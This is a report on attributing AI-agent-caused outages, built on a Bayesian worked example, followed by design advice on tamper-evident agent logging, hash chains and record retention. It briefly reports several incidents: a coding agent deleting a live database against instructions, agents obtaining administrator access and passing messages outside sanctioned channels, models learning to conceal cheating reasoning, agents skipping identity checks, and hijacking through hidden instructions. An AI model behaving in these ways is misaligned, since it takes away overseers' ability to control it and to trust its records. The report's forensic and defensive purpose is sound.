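Suppose freight-booking services in five countries stop working within the same hour, while purchasing agents from one platform are using all of them. The numbers in this example and its variations below are illustrative and don't estimate how often real outages have these causes.

Investigators first give each explanation a starting probability. They then make three findings and estimate how likely they would have been to make each one if a given explanation were true (the likelihood).

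| Illustrative numbers | Ordinary fault | Emergent agent failure | Hijacked agents | Ordered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of finding no attack tools | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood of spread that follows one agent platform's customers | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Likelihood of complete records and a replay that tie the harm to ordinary customer tasks | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

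Hijacked agents get 0.50 in the second row, for instance, because a hijacker can use the agents' own logins and leave no tools behind. An ordinary fault gets 0.05 in the third row because it would seldom affect only one agent platform's customers.

For each explanation, investigators multiply the starting probability by the likelihood. They then divide by the total for all four, so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

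*P*(explanation given finding) = *P*(explanation) × *P*(finding given explanation) / total for all explanations

For the first finding, the products are 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665, 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090, 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 and 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045. They total 0.825, so the probability of an ordinary fault rises to 0.665 / 0.825, or about 81 percent. The updated probabilities become the starting probabilities for the next finding.

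| Illustrative result, in percent | Ordinary fault | Emergent agent failure | Hijacked agents | Ordered attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| After finding no attack tools | 80.6 | 10.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| After the pattern of spread | 29.4 | 55.6 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| After the records and replay | 1.7 | 97.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| The same, if hijackers can falsify records more easily | 1.6 | 92.1 | 6.1 | 0.2 |

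After two findings, the probability of emergent agent failure is about 56 percent, and the combined probability of hijacking and ordered attack is about 15 percent. A government could do little with these estimates, because they leave open the possibility of an adversary and a nearly one in three chance that agents had nothing to do with the outage. The agents' records raise the probability of emergent failure to about 97 percent and lower the combined probability of hijacking and ordered attack to about 1 percent.

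In the last row, only the likelihood of the third finding under hijacking changes, from 0.03 to 0.20, assuming a hijacker could falsify the records more easily. The final probability would then be about 92 percent for emergent agent failure and about 6 percent for an adversary.

Comparing two explanations at a time makes it easier to see why. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another. Emergent agent failure starts out twice as probable as hijacking. The three findings favour agent failure with likelihood ratios of 1.8, 1.4 and 20, so the odds become 2 × 1.8 × 1.4 × 20, or about 101 to 1. The largest ratio, 20, comes from the records. If hijackers can falsify the records more easily, that ratio drops to 3 and the odds to about 15 to 1.

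The smallest likelihoods need the most care. *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) points out that tiny changes in some likelihoods can alter a ratio drastically, while large changes in others hardly matter. Raising 0.60 to 0.65 here would barely affect the result, but lowering 0.03 to 0.01 would triple the ratio. Few investigators could say from experience whether a hijacker would leave convincing false records 1% or 3% of the time.

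### Findings that depend on each other

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that, under any one explanation, one finding does not change the chance of another. This is often false. Suppose two security firms search the same logs, and neither finds attack tools. An investigator who counts these as separate findings would apply the same likelihoods twice, lowering the probability of an adversary from 8.5 percent after the first search to 3.5 percent after the second. But if both firms would miss the same things, the second search adds almost no evidence.

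The third finding combines the records and the replay for the same reason. The replay runs on the recorded inputs, so if someone has falsified them, the replay will probably support the false account. Treating the replay as a separate finding would then count the same forgery twice.

The first and third findings are also linked, though less obviously. A hijacker who left no tools is probably more careful than most, and so more likely to have tidied up the agents' traces. Investigators who find no tools should therefore ask how often hijackers who leave none would leave convincing records, which could well be more than 3 percent of the time.

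*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) recommends Bayesian networks for such cases. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which points stand for hypotheses and evidence, and arrows show which depend on which. Investigators could add a point for "someone altered the logs" and draw arrows from it to both the tool search and the agents' records. The calculation then accounts for the possibility that altered logs affected both, but it needs more likelihoods, which investigators will usually also have to guess.

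### Causes missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations an investigator has listed. Lund and Iyer (2016), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, note that an overlooked explanation gets a starting probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. In July 2026, Hugging Face considered two kinds of hostile person but not a developer running a test. A calculation limited to those two explanations would have given a hostile person as the cause, whatever evidence Hugging Face found.

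An explanation on the list can also be too broad. "Ordered attack" covers both an intruder who breaks into servers and an adversary who publishes a false price notice and lets thousands of legitimate agents react to it. The two would leave very different evidence. Lund and Iyer treat the likelihood for a broad explanation as an average of the likelihoods for the narrower explanations it covers, weighted by how plausible each explanation is.

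Ordered attack should be split into separate versions if one of them fits the evidence much better than the average. Suppose the false notice accounts for 0.02 of ordered attack's 0.15 prior probability. It would leave no attack tools, the failures would follow the platform's customers, and the records would tie the harm to ordinary customer tasks, because the agents were doing those tasks. Each of these three pieces of evidence is then as likely under the false notice as under emergent agent failure. With this change alone, the probability of emergent agent failure falls from 97 percent to about 81, and the probability of an adversary rises from about 1 percent to 17.

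More evidence of the same three kinds would not help, since none of it distinguishes between the two explanations. Investigators would have to find out who published the notice and whether it was true. In practice, the calculation may be most useful when it shows that two explanations predict every finding equally well, because investigators then know they need a different kind of evidence.

### Where the starting probabilities come from

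People will disagree about the starting probabilities, sometimes for political reasons. Treating all the explanations as equally probable avoids that argument, but the answer then depends on how someone has divided up the causes. With four explanations, an ordinary fault starts at 25 percent. If the list instead names bugs, bad updates, overload and broken equipment separately, there are seven explanations, and ordinary faults together start at 57 percent. *ARCANE* (2026), a proposed method for recognising the same attacker across several campaigns, starts with equal probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives, which is reasonable for a fixed list of known hacking groups.

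Running the calculation from several starting points is more informative. The table uses the same likelihoods as the worked example. "Adversary" covers both hijacking and ordered attack.

| Illustrative starting probabilities (ordinary, emergent, hijacked, ordered) | After two findings | After all three |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.70, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 | Emergent 56%, adversary 15% | Emergent 97%, adversary 1% |
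| All equal: 0.25 each | Emergent 66%, adversary 29% | Emergent 98%, adversary 2% |
| Attack expected: 0.30, 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 | Emergent 32%, adversary 53% | Emergent 92%, adversary 7% |
| Emergent failure thought rare: 0.79, 0.01, 0.05, 0.15 | Emergent 10%, adversary 28% | Emergent 76%, adversary 9% |

After two findings, an official who expected an attack would still think one more likely than not. The third finding, from the agents' records, brings that official's estimate close to the others'. Someone who thinks emergent agent failures are very rare stays further away. If that person starts with a probability of 0.001 for such a failure and 0.799 for an ordinary fault, the probability of an agent failure reaches only about 24 percent after all three findings, and an ordinary fault remains the most probable explanation. That view is defensible, because nobody has yet documented such a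 failure spreading across borders.

Base rates, here the share of large outages that had each cause, would help to settle this, but collections of agent incidents can't provide them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that people disclosed between 2022 and 2026. It lists 110 attacks or attempted attacks seen in real use and 92 failures with no adversary. The failures make up about 46 percent of these 202 records, but that figure doesn't establish what share of all real agent incidents are accidents.

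The records don't support that conclusion. They include only what people chose to publish, and the largest single source is one independent research site. Companies seldom report a safeguard that worked, and a campaign counts as one record however many victims it had. Removing a few sources can also change the results a great deal. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent took the action, 24 percent involved real harm, but the share is 40 percent without the ten largest sources.

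The registry also does not record how many agents were running without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. It leaves out outages in which AI had no part, so investigators cannot use it to work out the share of outages that agents cause, which is the figure they need. Kumar and colleagues say that their counts do not estimate how common failures are. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

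The registry's "no adversary" label depends on what the original source reported, so if a company mistook a hijacking for an accident, the registry would probably list it as an accident.

The collection is more useful for finding causes that investigators have left off their list. It includes a coding agent on the software platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues also checked a published set of 1,054 security tests for agents and found that every one involved an attacker. Someone who knew agents only from such tests might not think to look for a failure that no attacker caused.

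To measure the base rate, researchers would have to list every outage above a certain size, determine the cause of each using the same method, and record which agents were active. Until then, the starting probabilities are opinions, and investigators should say so when they publish them.

### Evidence that an adversary has chosen

The likelihoods assume that nobody is trying to influence the evidence. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) attributes the difficulty of identifying attackers partly to how easily they can plant false evidence. An adversary who wanted investigators to blame agents could choose victims from one platform's customer list. The likelihood of the second finding given such an attack would be perhaps 0.70 instead of 0.10. The probability of an adversary after two findings would then be 31 percent, about twice the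 original figure. The third finding would still bring it below 3 percent, provided the adversary couldn't tamper with the records.

Investigators can also calculate how much forgery could change the result at worst. If hijackers could falsify the agents' records so well that the third finding was just as likely under hijacking as under emergent agent failure, its likelihood would be 0.60 in both columns. The probability of emergent agent failure would still be about 82 percent, because the starting probabilities and the first two findings already favour it over hijacking by five to one. An official may find this figure more useful than the 97 percent, since it doesn't depend on using the records to distinguish a hijacking from an accident.

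### "No evidence of an attack" and "evidence of no attack"

Officials sometimes switch between "no evidence of an attack" and "evidence of no attack" within a minute, but the phrases mean different things. "No evidence of an attack" is the result of a search, and its value depends on how thorough the search was. "Evidence of no attack" is a finding that would be improbable if there had been an attack, such as complete records that trace the harm to customers' ordinary requests. In the worked example, finding no tools lowers the probability of an adversary from 20 percent to about 8 percent, while the agents' records lower it from 15 percent to 1 percent.

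Ruling out an attack is a claim about what happened, whereas having no indication of one is only about what officials had seen. Public statements about the November 2026 outages included both. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported that the administration saw no sign of a coordinated attack, state-sponsored activity or a malign actor. Matishak reports that before Congress, Clayton, the director of national intelligence, ruled out an orchestrated foreign attack, then added that officials did "not have any indication that it would be".

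Companies' statements also varied in strength. According to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026), the hotel group Marriott said its review had "found no indication" that its disruption was related to cybersecurity, while United Airlines said its problem was not related to cybersecurity. United's statement is stronger, so it needs stronger evidence, such as a confirmed cause.

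Duffy, the transportation secretary, gave more detail two days after the ground stop. According to Ma, he said the intelligence agencies had seen no chatter or "footprints" of the kind that usually accompany a cyberattack. He added that officials did not yet know the root cause and would tell the public if the FBI found something. He also acknowledged that nobody could yet say why the router in Amarillo, Texas, which had been in place for weeks, began flooding the network at the same time as the new one in Arkansas.

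That is close to a good provisional finding, because listeners could tell what officials had checked and what they still didn't understand. But Duffy discounted sabotage partly because the technician was a "good American patriot", which hardly changes the probability. The record of the technician's commands would be much better evidence.

### Wording the finding

Most readers of a finding will not see the calculation, so the wording has to convey how sure the investigators are. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the American intelligence agencies' rules for written analysis, also known as ICD 203, ties common phrases to ranges of probability:

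| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, emergent agent failure in the worked example is "likely" after two findings, though it clears that threshold by less than one percentage point. After the third finding it is "almost certain", or "very likely" if hijackers can falsify records more easily. The 15 percent chance of an adversary after two findings counts as "very unlikely". A minister might think that rules out an adversary, so it is safer to print the number beside the phrase.

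The standard separates the probability that something happened from confidence in that judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. An investigator might put the probability of emergent agent failure at 92 percent but have only moderate confidence in that figure, because the platform supplied most of the records. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Mullin combined the two in November when he said he was "98 percent confident".

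Separating likelihood from confidence has critics inside the intelligence agencies. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper that uses information up to 2019, call the two "separate but not separable". In their example, an analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and then report low confidence. They also found that agencies defined confidence differently and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Investigators can avoid much of this trouble by giving the reasons for their confidence, which are more useful than the label.

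Investigators should also report a range of likelihood ratios. Lund and Iyer, of the American standards institute NIST, object to experts presenting a single ratio as though it were a measurement, because another expert could reasonably choose different assumptions. They want experts to show how the ratio varies across all the assumptions that seem plausible. Investigators can use judgement in this. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), an international standard for interpreting forensic observations, covers opinions based directly on human judgement as well as those based on statistical models.

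A finding for the invented freight outage might read:

> Purchasing agents from one platform very likely caused the outage by reacting to one another, without anyone intending it (about 92 percent; between 76 and 98 percent under the other assumptions tested). It is very unlikely that an adversary hijacked the agents or ordered an attack (about 6 percent; between 1 and 17 percent). Confidence in these judgements is moderate because the platform supplied the agents' traces, and investigators could compare them with independent copies at only three of the five booking services. Investigators did not examine the platform's administrator accounts or the images that agents read, and they have not established who published the price notice that the agents reacted to. Proof that the notice was false, or a trace that differs from the recipient's copy, would make an adversary's involvement more likely.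 Matching copies from the other two services would raise confidence in the finding.

The outage and the numbers in this finding are invented. In a real finding, the third paragraph might matter most to another government, which could use it to see what its own investigators should check.

A government cannot decide what to do from the probabilities alone. A 6 percent chance that an adversary caused the outage may justify months of further searching, but it would be a poor basis for sanctions. Even a high probability of an attack would not identify the attacker.

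Findings will change as records arrive, and ODNI expects analysts to explain what new information or reasoning changed their judgement. In November, Duffy and Mullin each gave varying explanations for the ground stop. According to Matishak, this undercut the administration's attempts to reassure the public.

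## What agent platforms must record beforehand

In the invented freight outage, the agents' records were the most useful evidence for determining the cause, but investigators had only moderate confidence in their conclusion because the platform had supplied those records itself. Investigators cannot later recover a message that nobody saved, or show that the platform left nothing out. Platforms therefore need to record the right things before anything goes wrong, and in a way that lets an outsider who distrusts them check the records. Specialists call this preparation forensic readiness.

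### The fields an investigator needs

The list below is based on the questions that come up during an investigation. Most of the fields also appear in the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues or in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts.

| What to record | Question it answers | Explanations it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent and its principal, and the account it used for each action | Whose agent did this? | Ordered attack from emergent agent failure, if one principal turns out to control many of the agents |
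| Delegation chain, back to the wording of the first request | Who asked for this, and what did they ask for? | Ordered attack from emergent agent failure |
| Versions of the model, its standing instructions and its settings | Would the same agents do it again? | Ordinary fault from emergent agent failure, because a replay needs them |
| Every input, with its source | What did the agent read, and who wrote it? | Hijacked agents from emergent agent failure |
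| Tool calls in full, and their results | What did the agent do to the service that failed? | Ordinary fault from the explanations that involve agents |
| Messages between agents | Did one agent's action prompt another's? | Emergent agent failure from an attack in which each agent had its own orders |
| Memory reads and writes | Did the agent act on something saved earlier? | Hijacked agents from emergent agent failure, when the hostile text arrived weeks before |
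| Synchronised time | Did the agents act before the service failed or after? | Ordinary fault from emergent agent failure |
| Identifiers that both firms keep when a request passes between them | Are these two entries the same request? | Emergent agent failure across firms from separate faults that happened together |

Some of these fields are of little use without detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines AIMS, a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force. AIMS requires at least seven fields in an audit record, including the action an agent requested, but not the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. In an outage, an entry that reads "cancel booking" could refer to one booking or ten thousand.

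Approvals need similar care, because a human decision to go ahead is some of the best evidence of an attack that someone ordered. In an example Zhao constructed, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval on file. The confirmation shows only that the window registered a click under somebody's account. A separate server should therefore record each approval and exactly what the person approved.

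When an agent reads a web page, the platform should save the text as well as the address, since the page may change. Sardianos and colleagues propose that the recording system label each input with its source, so that an agent can't relabel a stranger's message as its principal's.

Each entry also needs a clock reading, an estimate of the clock's error, and a counter that goes up by one with each new entry. The counter preserves the order of entries within one recorder even if the clock jumps. When a message passes between firms, the sender should record when it was sent and the receiver when it arrived, so that investigators can correct for differences between their clocks.

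The proposals differ on whether to keep the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want platforms to keep it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information or trade secrets, and some model providers forbid customers from logging it. But reasoning helped to explain the Hugging Face intrusion, so an investigator would lose a lot without it. It seems better to keep it and restrict who can read it.

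Another objection to logging is that agents may behave differently if they know about it. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that were penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide that reasoning. Because the penalty taught them to hide it, platforms can reduce the risk by keeping investigators' logs out of training. They should also record every run, because an agent that can tell when it isn't being recorded can misbehave only then.

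### Recording outside the agent's reach

The software around the model usually writes the trace, so anyone who controls that software, including an agent that has broken into it, can falsify the trace as it is written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

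The researchers then made one coding agent's software falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The software also sealed each record with a hash chain, a common way to detect later changes. All 28 records passed the hash check because nobody had changed them after the software wrote them. A second record, kept by a process outside the software's control, revealed the falsification in all 28.

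That second record covered two things the software could not avoid doing: exchanging messages with the model, and starting programs or changing files on the computer. Anything missing from the agent's own record was an omission, and anything found only there was an invention or an alteration. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparing the records caught 64 of 66 alterations. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs without any tampering.

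Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues gave altered and genuine records to panels of three people. A majority of the panel noticed the change in only 37 percent of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the genuine ones.

The second record needs to cover the computer as well as the model. In one experiment, the software reported a failed test to the model as passed and wrote the same false result in the trace. The record of messages to the model then contained the false result too. But the computer had separately recorded how the test program ended, and this revealed the failure in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

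These experiments used coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Agents that buy goods or message other firms need more recording points. Sardianos and colleagues propose making a record whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory, or delegates a task. A simple program that takes no instructions from what it records would watch each point and sign its entries with a key held in a protected part of the processor. The recorders should run on a system the agents can't enter, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the package store they were using.

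The platform's own staff could still tamper with a record that the platform keeps. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about logs that accept only additions, since outsiders still have to trust the company that runs the log, even if it is under suspicion. Another company's copy is better evidence. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, which matched the second record exactly. That check is worth much less when the platform and the model provider are the same company, as in the Hugging Face case. Investigators would then need copies from the services the agents used.

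### How numbering and hashes expose a deletion

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, often called a fingerprint. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different records with the same fingerprint. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea of linking records with fingerprints to Haber and Stornetta, who wanted to prove when someone had created a document.

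A recorder links its entries by calculating each fingerprint from the entry's number, its content and the previous entry's fingerprint. Suppose the builder's agent in the calendar example reads a hidden instruction and cancels every booking. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Number | Content | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads a notice that the meeting has moved | none | 7c1e |
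| 2 | Agent reads a hidden instruction in the meeting notes | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Agent cancels every booking | b94a | 20d7 |
| 4 | Agent notifies 40 subcontractors | 20d7 | e5f3 |

If someone deletes entry 2 to make the cancellation look like the agent's own mistake, the entry numbers jump from 1 to 3. Entry 3 also records the previous entry's fingerprint as b94a, but the entry now before it has the fingerprint 7c1e. Either discrepancy shows that something is missing.

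A more careful forger would renumber the last two entries and replace b94a with 7c1e. That changes the fingerprint of the cancellation from 20d7 to, say, 61aa. The last entry includes that fingerprint, so the last entry's own fingerprint changes too, from e5f3 to perhaps 0c92. The forged log now has three entries that are consistent with one another. An investigator can detect the forgery only if someone outside the forger's control has kept e5f3.

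Deleting the last entry is even easier, because no later entry refers to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested deletions at ten places in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain exposed nine of the deletions but missed the one at the end.

### Publishing the fingerprints

The platform therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to somebody else at regular intervals. A busy platform can cover a whole batch of entries with a single fingerprint. It hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint, called the root, is left. If the batch contains a million entries, the platform can later prove that it contained a particular entry by supplying about 20 other fingerprints, or 640 bytes, without revealing any other entry. Each new root also includes the previous one, so a missing batch would be detectable.

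The roots go into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), these logs already protect billions of certificates.

Publishing the roots also stops a platform from giving different histories to different investigators, which could matter if two governments investigated the same outage. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten alternative versions of a log, each internally consistent. Comparing their roots with the published ones exposed all ten, while checking the chain and the batches exposed none.

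They published their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They argue that this is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone to trust. They put the price at $2.30 for 1,000 roots on a low-cost blockchain. A platform that published one root a minute would pay about $3.30 a day there, however many entries each root covered, and nearly $10,000 a day on Ethereum's main network. Where firms or governments can agree beforehand on a trusted log or time-stamping service, the blockchain is probably unnecessary.

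The interval between publications limits how much history an intruder can rewrite. If the platform publishes every minute, an intruder who takes over the recorder can rewrite at most about the last minute without contradicting a published root. The intruder can still falsify anything recorded after the takeover.

Fingerprints can also link the records of different firms. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, an agent that accepts a task from another firm's agent saves the fingerprint of the other agent's log entry for the request. Investigators can use this fingerprint to match the two firms' entries. If the requesting firm later alters its entry, the entry will no longer match the fingerprint in the other firm's log.

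### What these methods cannot prove

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the recorded entries, but not that the recorder captured everything. Zhao explains why with two imagined histories. In one, an agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes a third, forbidden action and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so an investigator couldn't tell from the log which history was real.

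An independent record can reveal an action that isn't in an agent's log, but it may not show who took it. In another part of Zhao's email example, the agent's log contains three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail server delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would not attribute the fourth email to anyone until another record shows who sent it.

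Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry only on a channel that the platform records. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a store meant for software packages, which probably would not have been on a list of their official message channels. A record of their tool calls should have captured many of the uploads and downloads, but someone would still have had to realise that these were messages. A program left running in the background could have sent more messages without any new tool call, so the platform would also have to record the network traffic leaving each sandbox.

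Gaps in the records matter most when investigators are trying to rule out a hijacking, because they need to know that the recorders covered every route an instruction could have taken to the agents.

Sardianos and colleagues have the platform publish a readiness statement before its agents start work. The statement lists the channels the platform records, the channels it knows it doesn't record, what it will keep for a replay, and for how long. The platform seals the statement with a fingerprint so that it can't change the statement later without detection. Investigators can then distinguish evidence that the platform never promised to keep from evidence that has gone missing. The statement can't list a channel that nobody at the platform has thought of.

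What investigators may conclude would depend on how well the platform had prepared. Without sealed recording, they could use a reconstruction only to suggest hypotheses. To name a principal as responsible, they would need a successful replay and matching records from independent organisations.

Under that rule, the reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion would count only as a hypothesis, because neither company had sealed its records this way. That seems too strict when the two companies' records matched on several unusual details and one company admitted its part. The rule is easier to defend when the platform denies involvement and had the chance to edit its records.

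### How far existing proposals cover the list

Ezell and colleagues give the broadest advice on what to record, including a history of changes to each model and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. They focus mainly on finding the causes of incidents at companies that cooperate, and do not explain how to detect false or missing entries. HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, covers most of the list and accounts for dishonest agents and recorders, but it is still only a design, so its cost and reliability are unknown.

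Investigators also need the platforms' records in compatible formats. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is a common vocabulary for describing where something came from. It can show that one agent acted on behalf of another, or that a message drew on a certain document. Sardianos and colleagues use it for their causal graph. PROV doesn't specify which events a platform should record or how to protect those records.

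OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for monitoring data, is closer to what engineers use every day. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specify how to record events such as starting an agent or running a tool. Greptime (2026), a database company, reports that the conventions were still marked as in development in May and had changed with every recent release. One change renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a search for the new name would miss older records. Platforms should therefore save the format version with each record.

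The conventions mainly help developers fix their own software. TinyFish observes that they identify which agent program ran, but not who authorised it or within what limits. A firm can add those fields itself, but another firm may not recognise them. Structured fields are still worth recording. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched plain text logs for one safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only that match.

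Agent identity is the least developed part of this record-keeping. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 46 percent of organisations ran agents on shared access keys and only 22 percent gave agents identities of their own. When agents share a key, the service they use can't identify which of them made a request.

Existing login systems can record that an agent is acting for a particular user, but only reliably for one step. Otsuka and colleagues found no system in use that could prove who had authorised the last action after that agent passed the job to a second, and the second to a third. They also found no standard for matching the logs of the firms involved. An agent can describe itself to others in a signed file under the A2A standard, but the signature doesn't show that the description is true.

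Platforms can't rely on agents to enforce identity checks. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a test in which agents were supposed to verify each other's credentials but occasionally agreed to skip this step. The software that carries their messages should reject any that lack valid credentials.

Work on standards is moving quickly. In April 2026, AIMS was a proposal by individuals, and its security section was unwritten. By September, an IETF working group had adopted a draft. Zhao reports that two general standards for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 and Europe's prEN 18229-1, were close to approval that month. Zhao would like such standards to require an independent second record for every kind of action that can do serious harm.

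### How much storage this takes

A platform that runs agents a million times a day, records 2 megabytes per run, and keeps the records for 180 days would need 360 terabytes of storage (1,000,000 × 2 megabytes × 180). The table assumes 40 entries per run.

| What the platform keeps for 180 days | Storage |
|---|---|
| Full records | 360 terabytes |
| A second, independent record, 1.08 times as large | 389 terabytes |
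| A compact record of 512 bytes for each entry | 3.7 terabytes |
| A 32-byte fingerprint for each entry | 230 gigabytes |
| One 32-byte fingerprint for each run | 5.8 gigabytes |

The figure of 1.08 is the minimum that Dai and colleagues calculated for their second record. The record they made was 2.78 times as large as the agents' own records, mostly because it saved a new copy of some files after every step. At 2.78 times, the second record would take about 1,000 terabytes. The figure of 512 bytes comes from tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

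Assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, the full records would cost $7,200 a month, or about a fortieth of a cent for each of the 30 million monthly runs. Agents that save screenshots could easily produce ten times as much data, but even then storage costs would be a weak objection for a large platform. Recording doesn't slow agents much either. In the same tests, it typically took about 48 microseconds per entry, although closing a batch took around 30 milliseconds. Building and maintaining recorders for many tools may well cost more than the storage, but no source gives a reliable figure.

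Keeping only a fingerprint for each entry cuts storage by more than 99.9 percent, so the platform could keep ten years of fingerprints in less than 5 terabytes. But investigators can't recover a message from its fingerprint, only check whether a copy that someone else kept is genuine. Sardianos and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the content for a limited time and the fingerprints for years.

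If the platform keeps a fingerprint for each entry, investigators can check a single message that a customer has saved, whereas with only one fingerprint for the whole run, they would need a complete copy of the run. Either way, the firms have to store the data in exactly the same form, because an extra space would change the fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict format that always writes the same content as the same bytes.

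How long platforms should keep the content is partly a legal question, but deleting it too soon can make an investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally deleted its commercial customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days. With that limit, Anthropic could not have reconstructed the April incident that it found in late July 2026. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, and for longer when agents handle money, use people's accounts or do other risky work.

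### Who can read the records

A full record of an agent's inputs may contain private emails, medical details and company plans. Keeping all of it for months in case of an outage is a serious intrusion, especially as most runs will never matter to an investigation. Platforms can reduce this intrusion by encrypting the content and storing it separately from the fingerprints.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key. If investigators need three entries out of a thousand, the platform can hand over only those three keys, and the investigators can check the decrypted text against the published root. But the platform also holds a master key for each batch, and a court that obtained it could read the whole batch.

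The platform can make old content unreadable by destroying the keys, without breaking the chain of fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that this would satisfy European privacy law. A fingerprint can reveal short or predictable content. Anyone who suspects that a message was either "yes" or "no" can hash both words and see which result matches the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this if the number stays secret.

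To trace an agent failure, investigators have to link one agent's actions to another's over time, and those links reveal how people and companies work, however well the platform protects the content. Otsuka and colleagues found no system that fully provides both linked records and privacy. A platform can at least publish its roots on a fixed schedule, so that outsiders can't tell from the publication times when its customers are busy.

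Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty. A platform may not want competitors to see its agents' standing instructions, and its customers may want to keep their prices private. Publishing a root reveals neither. Sardianos and colleagues propose that platforms disclose content only under legal process, with proof that it matches the root. Someone outside the company must still read the relevant entries, so the proposal reduces how much a company must reveal but doesn't remove the conflict.

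A large store of agent records would also attract thieves. *Beyond Predictable Paths* lists agents' login tokens among the details investigators may need. A thief who found a working token could use it to enter the same systems as the agent. The platform can save the token's fingerprint instead, which still lets investigators see whether two agents used the same token. Passwords may also appear in messages and tool results, so recorders should remove them where they can. The platform should keep the keys that decrypt the records on a separate system.

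*Beyond Predictable Paths* also warns that someone might attack a company to force it to disclose secrets in its incident report. Platforms therefore need to keep more than they publish. Investigators may need the exact text that an agent read, while the public report can often be limited to where the text came from and what the agent did next.

Some business customers pay to have the provider keep none of their data, which would make an outage involving their agents hard to explain. As a compromise, the customer could store the encrypted content while the platform kept the fingerprints. Investigators could then check whatever the customer handed over against the fingerprints and spot any missing entries, but they would still depend on the customer to have kept the content.

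## What law and practice provide, and how records cross borders

Companies that keep full records of their agents' activity mostly do so by choice. Some European and American laws require AI companies to keep logs or report serious incidents, but none of the main ones explicitly requires records of messages between agents. Even when a platform has good records, an investigator in another country may struggle to get them unless somebody suspects a crime.

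### Logging and reporting under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on logs apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. These systems include AI that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or acts as a safety component in a power grid, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that books freight or manages a calendar would not normally be high-risk.

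Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, such as the database searched and the staff who checked the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the Act sets no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

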